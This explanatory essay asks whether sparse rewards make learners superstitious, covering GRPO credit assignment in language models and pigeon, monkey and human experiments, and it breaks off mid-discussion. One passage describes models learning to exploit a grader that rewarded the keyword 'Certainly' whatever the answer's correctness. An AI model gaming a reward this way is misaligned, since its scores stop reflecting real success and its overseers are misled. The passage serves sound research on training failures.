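# Do sparse and intermittent rewards make learning agents superstitious?

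## What counts as a superstition in a learner, and three meanings of sparse reward

In the study of learning, a superstition is an action that past reward has made more likely, even though reward does not depend on it. Psychologists adopted the idea in the 1940s to describe the behaviour of pigeons. It applies to any system that changes its behaviour in response to reward, including language models, which developers now train partly by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

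Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem in four hundred words. The final number is right, so a grading program gives the answer one point. Partway through, the model wrote "Let me look at this from another angle" but then continued from the same angle, so the sentence contributed nothing. Training then makes answers like this one more likely, and the sentence is part of the answer. Does the model start writing the sentence more often? If so, does training on later answers remove the habit?

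### How reward changes a learner

Reinforcement learning is learning from the consequences of one's own actions. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic setup. A program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment and sometimes receives a number, called the reward. The agent's task is to learn a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of rewards. One complete run is called an episode. When a language model solves a problem, each action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of one), the policy is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, and the episode ends when the answer is complete.

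Developers can reward such an episode with a single score for the final result, called an outcome reward, or with scores for intermediate steps, called process rewards. Outcome rewards are easy to compute, since a program can compare a final number with an answer key, but they give only one score for a long series of actions. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts the length of answers to hard competition problems at 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more, and cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Working out which of the many earlier actions produced the final score is the problem of credit assignment.

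A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, hardly attempts to solve that problem. In the outcome-reward version that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, it runs like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt (64 of them in the original work).
2. A grader gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The average serves as the baseline, and the result is the answer's advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).
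4. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, within limits on how far the policy may move.

If two of the group's eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the useless sentence appears in a right answer, its tokens get +1.73, the same as the line of algebra that solved the problem. If it appears in a wrong answer, its tokens get −0.58, as does any good algebra in that answer.

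If only one of the eight answers is right, its advantage rises to about +2.65. This comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, gives extra weight to questions on which the answers vary little in correctness. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero. Such groups give no gradient, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) notes, so their rewards don't change the model.

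Process rewards reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the *DeepSeekMath* version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. A pointless remark in step two therefore still gets credit for good work in steps three and four.

So a single update can just as easily strengthen or weaken a sentence that had no effect on the reward. The net effect of thousands of updates depends on whether the sentence and the reward occur together more often than they would by chance.

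### Contingency and contiguity

Skinner, the behaviourist who gave pigeons food by the clock, did not think the distinction between those two things mattered much for learning. To call a reward contingent on a response, wrote Skinner, in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, "may mean nothing more than that it follows the response". Later researchers keep two ideas apart. Contiguity is closeness in time between an action and a reward. Contingency is a real dependence of the reward on the action, and the usual measure of it is a difference between two probabilities:

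ΔP = P(reward given the action) − P(reward given no action)

The value runs from +1, where the action always brings a reward that never comes otherwise, to −1, where the action reliably prevents it, as *Context and Time in Causal Learning* sets out. At zero, the action makes no difference. Imagine that the model from the opening example writes a hundred answers, with these results:

| | Rewarded | Not rewarded | Share rewarded |
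|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the useless sentence | 30 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Answers without it | 45 | 15 | 0.75 |

A reward came soon after the sentence thirty times, so there was a lot of contiguity. But ΔP is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, meaning the reward was just as likely without the sentence, and someone who looked only at the thirty successes would never notice.

Experimenters can vary contiguity and dependence separately. In *Temporal contiguity determines overshadowing and potentiation of human Action-Outcome performance*, people's responses produced an outcome either every time or two times in three, after a delay of either two or six seconds. The longer delay weakens contiguity but leaves the dependence intact. Superstition experiments instead remove the dependence while leaving plenty of close pairings between response and outcome.

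ΔP can be misleading when it is computed from a log of past behaviour. Suppose the model writes its useless sentence mostly on easy problems, so that 36 of the 40 answers with the sentence are right, compared with 39 of the 60 without it. ΔP is then 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25, even though deleting the sentence would not change how many answers are right. ΔP measures contingency only if nothing else differs between occasions with and without the action, which in practice means that somebody has to intervene.

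### What "sparse" can mean

People who call a reward sparse may have any of three quantities in mind.

Reward rate is how often reward arrives, per trial or per minute. A model that solves one problem in two hundred has a low reward rate. Intermittent reward follows the effective action only some of the time, as when a lever produces a reward on one press in ten. Feedback density is how many separate decisions within an episode get their own feedback, ranging from one score at the end to a score for every step.

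These three can vary independently. A model that solves nine problems in ten is rewarded often, but if each ten-thousand-token answer gets only one score, its feedback density is as low as possible. A rat that gets food on every tenth lever press is on intermittent reward, but if it presses sixty times a minute, it still eats six times a minute. A grader that marks every line of a proof gives dense feedback even if it marks nearly all of them as incorrect. An experiment that changes one of these quantities is not evidence about the others, and much apparent disagreement about sparse reward comes from overlooking this.

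Delayed rewards are different from sparse ones, though Pignatelli and colleagues complain that the literature often confounds the two. An action may cause a reward every time, but only after a delay. They call rewards sparse when actions rarely influence the outcome, which is closest to a low reward rate in a task where few action sequences succeed. Delay matters for superstition because many learning methods assign credit by a rule of thumb that favors recent actions. If an agent picks up the right key and then wanders for a hundred steps before the door opens, such a rule will strengthen the wandering.

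The terms for arranging rewards come from animal laboratories, where a schedule is the rule that decides when a reward is due. On a ratio schedule, reward depends on the number of responses. A fixed ratio of ten rewards every tenth press, and a variable ratio of ten rewards one press in ten on average. On a fixed-interval schedule, the first response after a set time since the last reward produces the next one (Staddon and Simmelhag, 1971), and on a variable-interval schedule that time varies. The animal still has to respond on interval schedules, but pressing faster gains it little. On a time schedule, food comes after a fixed or varying time whatever the animal does. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reviews what animals and people do on time schedules. Only time schedules deliver reward independently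 of responses, so only they make ΔP zero for every action by design.

How far results from those laboratories apply to trained networks is debatable. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, makes a moderate case for the comparison. He argues that conditioning and deep learning both involve gradual, error-driven adjustment from feedback, but that modern AI systems see vastly more data than any person does and use learning algorithms with no known biological implementation. That seems about right as a working view. The animal findings suggest which effects to look for in a network, but the size and even the direction of an effect have to be measured in the network itself.

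### Four ways to end up with a useless habit

The simplest kind is pure coincidence, where reward comes at fixed times or at random and some action happens to precede it. Skinner's explanation of how this could produce a habit is known as adventitious reinforcement. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) summarise it as a positive feedback loop in which an accidental pairing makes the action more frequent, and so more likely to be under way when the next reward arrives. Training a language model with random rewards creates the same opportunity. But the actions reinforced by coincidence need not be useless. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), on training with coin-toss rewards, suggests that some of the random updates reinforce useful behaviour that the prompt had already elicited.

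A confounded cue is a feature that occurs alongside reward, or alongside the right action, during training but causes neither. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, built such cases on purpose. They attached a tag to factual questions, where a web search helps with or without the tag, and left mathematics questions untagged. If the trained model then searches the web because a mathematics question carries the tag, it has learned a false signal for when to use a real skill. Their definition requires that the cue raise the probability of using the tool and that using the tool bring no advantage on the problem at hand.

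The useless sentence was an example of accompanying behaviour, which is something the learner itself does in rewarded episodes that adds nothing to the reward. It involves no cue or random grader, and the grader can be perfectly accurate and the answer correct. Yang and colleagues also describe a version in which an agent runs a search, ignores the result and answers correctly anyway. A test that checks only final answers will not detect the unnecessary search.

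Exploiting a grader's false positives can look like superstition, but it isn't by the definition used here. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models with a grader that gave full reward to any output containing a chosen keyword, such as "Certainly", whether or not the answer was right. Suppose a model solves 40% of its problems. It earns reward with probability 0.4 without the word and 1 with it, so ΔP for writing "Certainly" is 0.6. The word doesn't help the model do arithmetic, but a model that learns to open every answer with it is responding to a real contingency, created by a fault in the grader.

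A superstition differs from a coincidence in that the learner can bring the error about. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random grader errors, which a policy can learn neither to trigger nor to avoid, from systematic ones, which are tied to some property of the response. They call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it. A grader that passes one in five wrong answers at random creates lucky pairings of wording and reward, but no word or phrase gets more of them than any other.

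### How to tell whether a habit is a superstition

For an action to count as a superstition, it must have no effect on reward, and past reward must be the reason the learner takes it often. Each condition needs its own test.

To test the first, an experimenter removes the action and checks whether reward changes. In Zhang's exact version, the experimenter returns to the state just before the action, continues once with the action and once with a replacement drawn from a stated set, keeps the same rules for everything that follows, and averages the difference in reward over many such pairs. For the useless sentence, this means rewinding the answer to the preceding full stop and letting the model finish with and without the sentence. The result can depend on the replacement, so deleting the sentence may give a different answer from swapping it for another.

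Logs alone cannot always show whether an action helps, as Zhang proves with an example. A hidden coin flip decides whether the agent acts, and every recorded episode earns a reward of one. In one possible world, the agent would always have earned the reward if it had acted in every episode, and would have failed half the time if it had never acted. In another, the reverse is true. The recorded text, actions and rewards are identical in both worlds, so no method that uses only the log can determine whether the action helps or harms.

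Establishing the second fact requires a comparison with a learner that never had the pairing. Many useless sentences are already common in a model's output before it receives any reward, because people write them too. Yang and colleagues therefore compared tool use on each question with and without the tag, and did the same for a model trained without tags. Without that second model, they could have mistaken a response to a tag that sounds like web search for a learned habit.

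Animal researchers often use yoking, in which one animal's actions control the rewards and a partner gets the same rewards regardless of what it does. The weakness of this method is that the two animals are different individuals. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, avoided this problem by using two copies of one language model. The first copy received a reward with probability 0.9 after one pair of answers and 0.1 after any other pair, a ΔP of 0.8. The second copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered.

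Both copies were first trained to give the rewarded pair. Over eight such experiments, the copies in control gave it in 4,039 of 4,096 episodes and their twins in only 634, even though the twins received reward in about nine in ten episodes. The pair also carried a small penalty, which the twins could avoid by answering differently. Because this real contingency discouraged them from giving the pair, the result doesn't show that they didn't develop a superstition. A cleaner test of superstition would compare a yoked copy that faced no such penalty with a copy that received no reward at all. Schulz was instead studying how fast the copies learned a new task afterwards.

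None of these tests shows belief. Skinner wrote only that the bird behaves "as if" its actions caused the food. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* instead treats superstitions as private convictions that may never show in behaviour. People can be asked what they believe, but their answers do not always match their actions. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* measured the two separately while adding free rewards that weakened the link between action and outcome, and found such a mismatch. For the same reason, Ingvarsson and Fernandez object to experiments that infer superstitious behaviour from what participants reported about their control. Likewise, a language model's raised probability of writing a sentence is a fact about its policy, and whether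 the model would also judge the sentence to be helpful has to be measured separately.

Whether sparse reward makes learners superstitious is therefore three questions, about acquisition, persistence and feedback. The first is whether a useless action becomes more frequent than it would be in a learner without the pairing. The second is how long the action lasts once the pairings stop, or once reward stops altogether. The well-known persistence of intermittently rewarded actions is relevant here. The third is whether more feedback, or more detailed feedback, changes either result. These questions may have different answers. Skinner reported that food once a minute was much less effective at establishing a habit than food every fifteen seconds, yet one bird that had already formed its habit kept it up undiminished when food came only every two minutes.

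## Experiments that gave animals and people rewards they had not earned

In his 1948 experiment, Skinner reduced pigeons to 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach at regular intervals, usually every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing, and left it there for five seconds. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third jerked its head upwards as though lifting a bar. Two swung their heads and bodies from side to side, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of these habits had been noticeable while the birds were getting used to the cage, before the clock started.

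Skinner attributed the habits to coincidental timing, and he expected short intervals to produce them best for two reasons. First, a pigeon's behaviour becomes more varied as time passes after a meal. Two seconds after the hopper leaves, the bird is nearly always close to it and facing the same wall, but after ten seconds it could be anywhere in the cage. When meals come close together, the bird is therefore likely to be doing the same thing at the second meal as at the first. Second, long intervals leave time for more repetitions that bring no food, which weaken the habit.

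He conceded that feeding pigeons on a fixed schedule somewhat favors certain behaviors. Food every 15 seconds in effect rewards whatever pigeons tend to do 15 seconds after eating, and they may tend to do only a few things then. Later critics based their arguments on the same point.

Skinner reported very few measurements, all from one bird, and only described the others. That bird's sharp head turn grew over many hours into a hop from the right foot to the left. He put it on a drum-like sensor that registered each step and gave it food once a minute. It rested for 10 to 20 seconds after each meal and then hopped rapidly until the next one. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, lists what Skinner's report leaves out, including the number of sessions, how he identified each response and how close in time each response came to the food. In the B. F. Skinner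 Foundation's extract from his later book *Upon Further Reflection*, Skinner wrote that he was "quite sure of my original observation" and had often repeated it as a lecture demonstration, with food every 20 seconds.

### Pigeons that ended up doing the same thing

If chance determines which habit a bird forms, different birds should form different habits. Two research teams tested this by recording everything their pigeons did between meals.

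Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, gave four pigeons free food either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged eight seconds. Each bird spent between 26 and 111 daily sessions on each schedule, with 64 meals per session, while an observer logged 16 kinds of behaviour. Eventually the birds' behaviour between meals settled into two phases. Soon after eating, the birds circled, flapped their wings, pecked the floor or moved along the wall. These interim activities differed from bird to bird and rarely came just before food. Each bird then began its terminal response, which on the 12-second schedule started six to eight seconds after the last meal and continued until the next. All four birds ended up with the same terminal response, pecking at the wall that held the hopper.

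The way this pecking began is even harder to reconcile with Skinner's explanation. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the food opening than doing anything else. Food regularly arrived while they were in that position, so chance rewards should have strengthened this action most. One of them, Bird 49, did almost nothing else for seven sessions, during which the action was closely paired with food hundreds of times. In the eighth session it switched to pecking the wall and never went back, even though it had not pecked the wall in any earlier session and so had never received food while doing it.

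The birds did seem to have learned when food was likely. The varying schedule happened to contain no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird that had waited 13 seconds would have to wait at least another eight. Two of the birds pecked less during this gap, and one briefly went back to circling. This looks more like Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a signal that food is coming, than like a random movement being rewarded. Here the signal was the time since the last meal. Staddon and Simmelhag thought this explained most but not all of their results. It doesn't explain, for instance, why the birds pecked at the wall rather than at the hopper.

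Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, ran nine experiments using Skinner's 15-second interval in a much larger chamber. In the first, four pigeons behaved almost identically. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper, then returned to its wall, where they stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with their breasts, scratched at it with their feet and bobbed or swung their heads. This pattern appeared within the first two sessions. Several of the rituals Skinner described look like parts of it. The birds he saw turning may have been circling away after eating, and those he saw swinging like pendulums may have been waiting at the wall for more food.

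Timberlake and Lucas then tried to disturb the pattern, using four birds each time:

| What they changed | What chance strengthening would lead one to expect | What the birds did |
|---|---|---|
| They trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then switched to free food | The trained action is frequent, so food keeps following it and it lasts | Pecking and turning declined quickly, and the usual movements at the wall replaced them |
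| They stopped the food for 12 sessions, then restarted it | Chance may pick out a new habit | The birds went back to the same movements |
| They gave food for staying close to the hopper | A real contingency strengthens staying there | No consistent increase |
| They withheld food whenever the bird was close to the hopper | The birds stay away and take up arbitrary new habits | All four began the usual movements anyway; one persisted, and the rest mostly stood to one side or circled |

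The second row shows a test of one of Skinner's findings. When he stopped and restarted the food for his hopping bird, the hopping came back. When he did it again, the bird started walking about the cage instead, and he took the change as a sign that the food had reinforced a new behavior by chance. None of the four birds in the later experiment showed such a change.

Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food brings out the movements pigeons use when foraging. To test this, they moved the hopper to the middle of the floor. Two of the four birds then walked in circles with their heads down, much as pigeons do when searching the ground for grain, but the other two still spent time bobbing at a wall. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment in which ring-necked doves given the same treatment behaved much like pigeons, while chickens scratched and pecked at the floor.

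The two teams' results differ on pecking, which Timberlake and Lucas hardly saw. The breed of pigeon, which they suggested might matter, can't fully explain the difference, because the four birds that got food regardless of their behavior in Staddon and Simmelhag's experiment were White Carneaux, the breed Timberlake and Lucas mostly used. Length of training is a more likely explanation. When Timberlake and Lucas ran four birds for 50 sessions, one began pecking the wall often around session 20 and another around session 45.

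The movements at the wall still count as superstition, but accidental pairings between a movement and a meal don't explain where they came from.

### Making an earned reward free

Chance pairings might still sustain a habit that something else started. To test this, experimenters first taught pigeons to peck a key, a small disc on the wall, for food on an interval schedule. They then delivered food at similar intervals whether or not the birds pecked. The birds were pecking steadily when the schedule changed, so much of the free food would still arrive just after a peck. If that close timing were enough to sustain the habit, the pecking should have continued.

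Birds that had earned food by pecking mostly did not keep up their pecking when the food became free. In many of the experiments that Ingvarsson and Fernandez review, pecking declined, often to almost nothing. One of these experiments matched the earned and free schedules at intervals from 5 to 240 seconds. In a 1968 experiment with three birds, Zeiler found that free food lowered the rate of pecking in all of them. When the free food came at fixed times, the birds also pecked faster and faster as the next meal approached, regardless of how they had spaced their pecks before. Zeiler interpreted this to mean that the events closest to the food mainly affected how much a bird pecked, while the timing of the food determined the pattern of pecking.

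In an important exception, Neuringer (1970), *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck-Produced Reinforcements*, rewarded inexperienced pigeons for only their first three pecks, then gave them food at varying times whether or not they pecked. The birds kept pecking. Gleeson and colleagues obtained the same result in 1989. Three rewards is so little training that a deeply ingrained habit is unlikely to explain the pecking.

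Autoshaping is another possible explanation. In 1968, Brown and Jenkins found that they could get hungry pigeons to peck a key just by lighting it for a few seconds before each meal. The pecks did not have to earn food, and fewer than a hundred pairings of light and food were usually enough. In 1969, Williams and Williams made each peck turn off the light and cancel the meal, but the pigeons still pecked. A pigeon may therefore peck a lit key because the light has been paired with food, even if pecking has never produced food. Ingvarsson and Fernandez raise this objection to several of the older experiments, including Neuringer's, because they used coloured or flashing lights without controlling for autoshaping.

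Epstein and Skinner (1980), in *Resurgence of responding after the cessation of response-independent reinforcement*, got pigeons to peck rapidly at a moving dot that came before food. When they removed the correlation between dot and food, pecking dropped almost to zero. Food still arrived, and some of it could have followed a peck by accident, but that did not keep the birds pecking.

### Whether pigeons can tell what they caused

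In 1978 Killeen tested whether pigeons could tell if they had caused a change. The pigeons pecked a lit key, which went dark either because of a peck or on its own. They then chose between two side keys, one of which gave a reward if the bird had caused the change and the other if it hadn't. They chose correctly 80–90% of the time, which seems to count against the simple account that superstitious animals can't tell a reward they produced from one that would have come anyway.

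Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2023), in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability*, repeated the procedure with six pigeons and compared three events: the key going dark, a three-second blackout and a three-second meal. The pigeons were most accurate at judging whether they had caused the key to go dark, less accurate for blackouts, and close to chance for meals. This suggests that pigeons are poor at judging their own part in producing food, the event that matters for Skinner's experiment.

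The birds showed no general tendency to act as if they had caused the food when they couldn't tell, so their uncertainty does not complete his explanation. When they made errors, they tended to choose the right-hand side key, regardless of what it stood for. Gomes-Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracy after food may also have had little to do with judging causes. To eat, a pigeon must turn away from the keys, which could disrupt its memory or its position in front of the correct key.

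### Monkeys that ranked unranked pictures

Superstition can also be a preference between options when the choice does not affect the reward. Jin, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement*, showed three rhesus monkeys pairs of pictures and let them touch one. Some pairs came from a set of five pictures with a hidden ranking, and touching the higher-ranked picture always earned a drink. Other pairs came from a set of five with no ranking, where reward was random. The experimenters mixed the two kinds of trial without signalling which was which, and used new pictures each day. In training, the monkeys saw only four of the ten possible pairs from each set. The test included all ten, so the experimenters could check whether any preference carried over to new pairs.

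The monkeys learned the real ranking, and they also chose among the unranked pictures as though those had a ranking. They did so under two reward rules. Under the neutral rule, the chance of a drink matched the monkey's recent success on the ranked pictures, about 75%, whichever picture it touched. Under the discouraging rule, having favourites earned the monkeys fewer drinks, because a picture became more likely to be rewarded each time it was passed over. The chance of reward for a picture was 1 − 0.7ⁿ⁺¹, where n is the number of times the monkey had passed it over since last choosing it. A picture that the monkey had just chosen was rewarded 30% of the time, but one that it had passed over four times was rewarded 83% of the time.

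Jin and colleagues compared the monkeys with a simulated learner using Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of each picture's value and moves it a little towards each reward received. They measured how strongly choices followed a consistent order, with these average results for the unranked pictures (a larger number means a stronger order):

| | Random choosing | Q-learning | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
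| Neutral rule | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Discouraging rule | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

The first row shows what adventitious reinforcement would produce, with a simple simulated reward learner developing about as much false order from random rewards as a monkey does. In the second row, the simulated learner loses its preferences because they bring no benefit, but the monkeys keep a good part of theirs. Under the second row's reward rule, two of the three monkeys also carried their order over to the new pairs.

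So rewards can't be the only cause of the monkeys' rankings. On the unranked pictures, the monkeys were as likely to stay with a picture after losing as after winning, which also suggests that recent rewards had little influence. Jin and colleagues think the monkeys may have generalised from the ranked sets. All three had practised ranking tasks before, one for a month and two for years, and most such tasks have a correct answer. A monkey might also like some pictures better than others. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to test monkeys that had never seen a ranked set, and give some of them no rewards linked to the pictures.

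People do something similar. *Superstitious Ordering Despite Discouragement* used a discouraging rule with participants, some of whom saw combinations of geometric shapes and others natural images. Both groups formed significant orderings, and Q-learning didn't explain their choices either.

### People with levers and buttons

Whether the experimenter tells people there is something to find affects whether they become superstitious. In a 1987 experiment by Ono, 20 students sat in front of three large levers and received points on a counter at fixed or varying intervals that averaged 30 or 60 seconds. Nobody asked them to pull the levers. Only three students developed a persistent superstitious habit. Ingvarsson and Fernandez take this to mean that superstitious conditioning, if it happened at all, is not common.

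In 1963, Catania and Cutts found a much higher rate of superstition with a different arrangement. People had two buttons. Presses on one earned rewards on a variable-interval schedule averaging 30 seconds, and presses on the other never earned anything. Most participants pressed both. A participant might typically press the useless button a few times, switch, and then earn a reward on the working button. The useless presses were a case of accompanying behaviour, because they repeatedly came shortly before a reward.

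The experimenters then added a changeover delay, so that a press could not earn a reward until some time after the person switched buttons. People stopped pressing the useless button. This is consistent with the idea that close pairings with reward had maintained the habit, since the delay separates the useless presses from the reward. But the delay also changed the effect of switching. Before, pressing the useless button hardly delayed the next reward, because on an interval schedule a reward that has come due stays available until the next press on the working button. Afterwards, each switch to the useless button postponed the reward. The participants may have stopped because rewards no longer closely followed the useless presses, or because switching now delayed their rewards.

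Ingvarsson and Fernandez also object that nobody showed that reward had raised the rate of useless pressing. A person facing two similar buttons might press both even without rewards. A comparison group with the same two buttons and no rewards would have helped to settle this.

### How much do chance pairings explain?

Defenders of adventitious reinforcement can cite Neuringer's pigeons, the useless button, and the differences between birds that remained even in Timberlake and Lucas's experiments. Some of those pigeons scratched more than others and some swung their necks more, so chance may have shaped the details of a movement that began as foraging.

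Timberlake and Lucas doubted this compromise. If instinct supplies the movements and accidental rewards then shape them, birds should behave alike at first and differ more later. They had the impression that behaviour instead varied more at the beginning and later settled into the common pattern, though they admit this was not a precise test. They also thought it odd that rare accidental pairings with reward should control a movement that deliberate rewards for staying near the hopper had hardly changed.

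In therapy, behaviour analysts often treat a problem behaviour by working out what rewards it, such as attention, and then giving that reward on a timed schedule, whatever the client is doing. They use this method because it usually reduces the behaviour. Attention still sometimes follows the behaviour by chance, so if accidental pairings were powerful, many clients should continue it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez find only limited evidence of this, and describe such effects as rare and short-lived.

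On balance, chance pairing of actions with food seems a poor explanation for what hungry pigeons do when fed on a timer. It may still explain why an already frequent action persists for a while, especially when it comes just before an action that really works. The evidence for that is more limited than Skinner's fame would suggest, and the best human example has a serious confound.

### Feeling in control when the contingency is zero

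In another line of research, people judge how much control they have over an outcome. In the usual task, a person decides on each trial whether to act, for example by pressing a button, and then sees whether the outcome occurs. The experimenter makes the outcome equally likely whether or not the person acts, so ΔP is zero and the person has no control. Afterwards, the experimenter asks how much control the person had.

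People often give a higher answer, and two things push it up. According to the earlier work summarised by Lu, Teng and Zhang (2024), in *The Development of Superstitions in Uncontrollable Environment*, ratings rise when the desired outcome is more frequent and when the person is more actively involved. Some invented numbers make it easier to see why. Here are the expected results of 100 trials for three people, none of whom has any control:

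| | Acted, outcome came | Acted, no outcome | Didn't act, outcome came | Didn't act, no outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on 80 trials, outcome probability 0.8 | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Acts on 80 trials, outcome probability 0.2 | 16 | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| Acts on 20 trials, outcome probability 0.8 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 16 |

The first person sees 64 successes right after acting, while the other two see only 16 each. Anyone who judges mainly by the first column will feel much more in control in the first row. The first person also has only 20 trials without the action in which to learn that the outcome happens anyway, and someone who acts on every trial has none.

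Despite this bias, people are somewhat sensitive to whether their actions cause an outcome. Gomes-Ng and colleagues cite an experiment by Chatlosh and others in which students tapped a telegraph key and rated how much the tapping caused points to come or go. Their ratings roughly followed the real probability that a tap would produce the outcome. People more readily see a causal link when the outcome follows the action closely or is more valuable.

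Lu and colleagues wanted a task that allowed more varied behavior than pressing a single button. They analyzed 281 participants after excluding inattentive ones. Participants had 100 attempts to produce a rewarding sequence of keypresses using any combination of four keys. Rewards came at random, whatever the sequence, at a rate of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% depending on the group. In one version, participants predicted their chance of reward before each outcome and rated their control after every ten attempts. In the other, they gave ratings only at the end.

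Ratings of control rose with the reward rate up to 50%, then levelled off. People's beliefs about the reward rate predicted their sense of control better than the true rate did, with strong evidence for the difference (a Bayes factor of about 11). People tended to overestimate low rates and underestimate high ones. In the 10% group, those who felt more in control also overestimated how often they had won by more, but there was no such relation in the 90% group.

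The two beliefs also seemed to reinforce each other. Participants who predicted more rewards over the last ten attempts then reported more control, and those who reported more control predicted more rewards over the next ten, even after allowing for their earlier predictions. This loop might sustain a false belief, although a correlation over time does not prove that either belief causes the other. Making predictions during the game also seemed to help, as people asked to do so estimated the reward rate more accurately and claimed less control than people who were asked only at the end.

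Unlike most judgement studies, this one also recorded what people did. The 10% group tried the widest variety of sequences, and the variety shrank as the reward rate rose. In every group except the 90% one, participants were at least 15 percentage points more likely to repeat a sequence after a win than after a loss. That counts as superstition, though only from one attempt to the next. The people with the largest difference also tended to feel more in control. *The formation of superstitions in an uncontrollable environment*, which used the same kind of keypress task, likewise found that people repeated themselves after wins and switched after losses, and that those with high reward rates converged on a few patterns.

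Someone in the 90% group who settles on one sequence wins nine times out of ten and has little reason to try another, so they may never find out that every other sequence would have worked just as well. People in the 10% group keep losing and switching, which lets them see that no sequence works better than any other.

### Rare rewards and rare punishments

These experiments all concern reward rate, and most suggest that people and pigeons pick up fewer false habits when free rewards are rarer. Skinner found this when he compared short and long intervals between rewards. When Timberlake and Lucas shortened the interval from 15 seconds to nine, three of four birds made the movements at the wall more often, and the fourth pecked more. They also cite work by Innis and colleagues in which pigeons hardly ever pecked when the interval was longer than 12 seconds, though other movements at the wall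 continued at intervals of up to five minutes. The human ratings of control fit the same pattern, at least when the reward rate was below 50%.

The pigeon and human results probably have different causes, so their agreement supports a general law less than it appears to. More frequent food may bring out more foraging in a pigeon, whereas a person pressing keys is counting coincidences between presses and rewards. People who are rarely rewarded can still have an illusion of control. In the 10% group, those who felt most in control also overestimated their winnings the most.

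Two experiments that Aeschleman and colleagues published in 2003 seem to show the reverse. They told some participants to keep the word "good" on a computer screen and others to stop the word "bad" from appearing. The words came and went regardless of what anyone did. In the first experiment they appeared every six seconds or every six minutes, and in the second every 15 seconds or never. In both, the people trying to prevent "bad" who rarely or never saw it were the most confident that they had found a method that worked. In the first, they also claimed the most control. Aeschleman and colleagues concluded that superstition is more likely when people are trying to escape something unpleasant, and more likely still when the unpleasant thing is rare.

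These were ratings rather than records of habits, and the conflict with the other results may arise from how reward is defined. For a person trying to prevent a bad event, success is a stretch of time in which it doesn't happen. Someone who sees "bad" every six seconds fails ten times a minute, while someone who never sees it succeeds all the time, whatever they do. The second person's reward rate is therefore similar to that of the keypress players who won on 90% of their attempts.

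## Experiments on how long behaviour lasts after rewards stop

Skinner reported what happened after the food stopped for only one of his pigeons, the hopping bird that he had fed once a minute. It then hopped more than 10,000 times before slowing to few or no hops in 10 or 15 minutes. Skinner says his birds typically made five or six movements in 15 seconds, and at that rate 10,000 hops would take seven or eight hours.

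He then switched the clock back on. The bird had hardly hopped for 20 minutes, so the first meal is unlikely to have followed a hop. Even so, hopping increased slightly after that meal and more after the next, then climbed smoothly back to its old rate. Ingvarsson and Fernandez leave out this recovery when they retell the story, but it matters because it means the bird had stopped hopping without losing the habit.

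Gallistel (2012) writes in *Extinction from a rationalist perspective* that most theorists no longer believe animals lose what they have learned when rewards stop. They think the animal learns something new that holds the trained action back, and that the action can return when conditions change.

It is hard to judge how persistent ten thousand hops after the food stopped really was, because Skinner had no second bird for comparison, such as one that got food every 15 seconds or one that earned its food by hopping. There is a reason to expect persistence, though. Allowing for its rest after eating, the bird probably hopped about 15 times per meal, so most hops brought nothing even while food was still being delivered. Although hopping never earned food, the bird's experience was a lot like intermittent reward, which is the best-known way of making behaviour last.

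### The partial reinforcement extinction effect

In 1939 Humphreys trained people to blink at a light by following it with a puff of air to the eye. Some people got the puff on every trial and others on a random half of the trials. Once the puffs stopped, the second group kept blinking at the light for longer. Other experimenters found the same pattern in rats working for food, which is more clearly a reward than a puff of air. Jenkins and Stanley reviewed the field in 1950 and found the pattern in nearly every experiment they had collected. Psychologists call it the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

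The effect is hard to explain with the simplest idea of learning. If each reward strengthens an action a little and each failure weakens it a little, an animal that gets food half the time should finish training with a weaker habit than one that always gets food, and so give up sooner.

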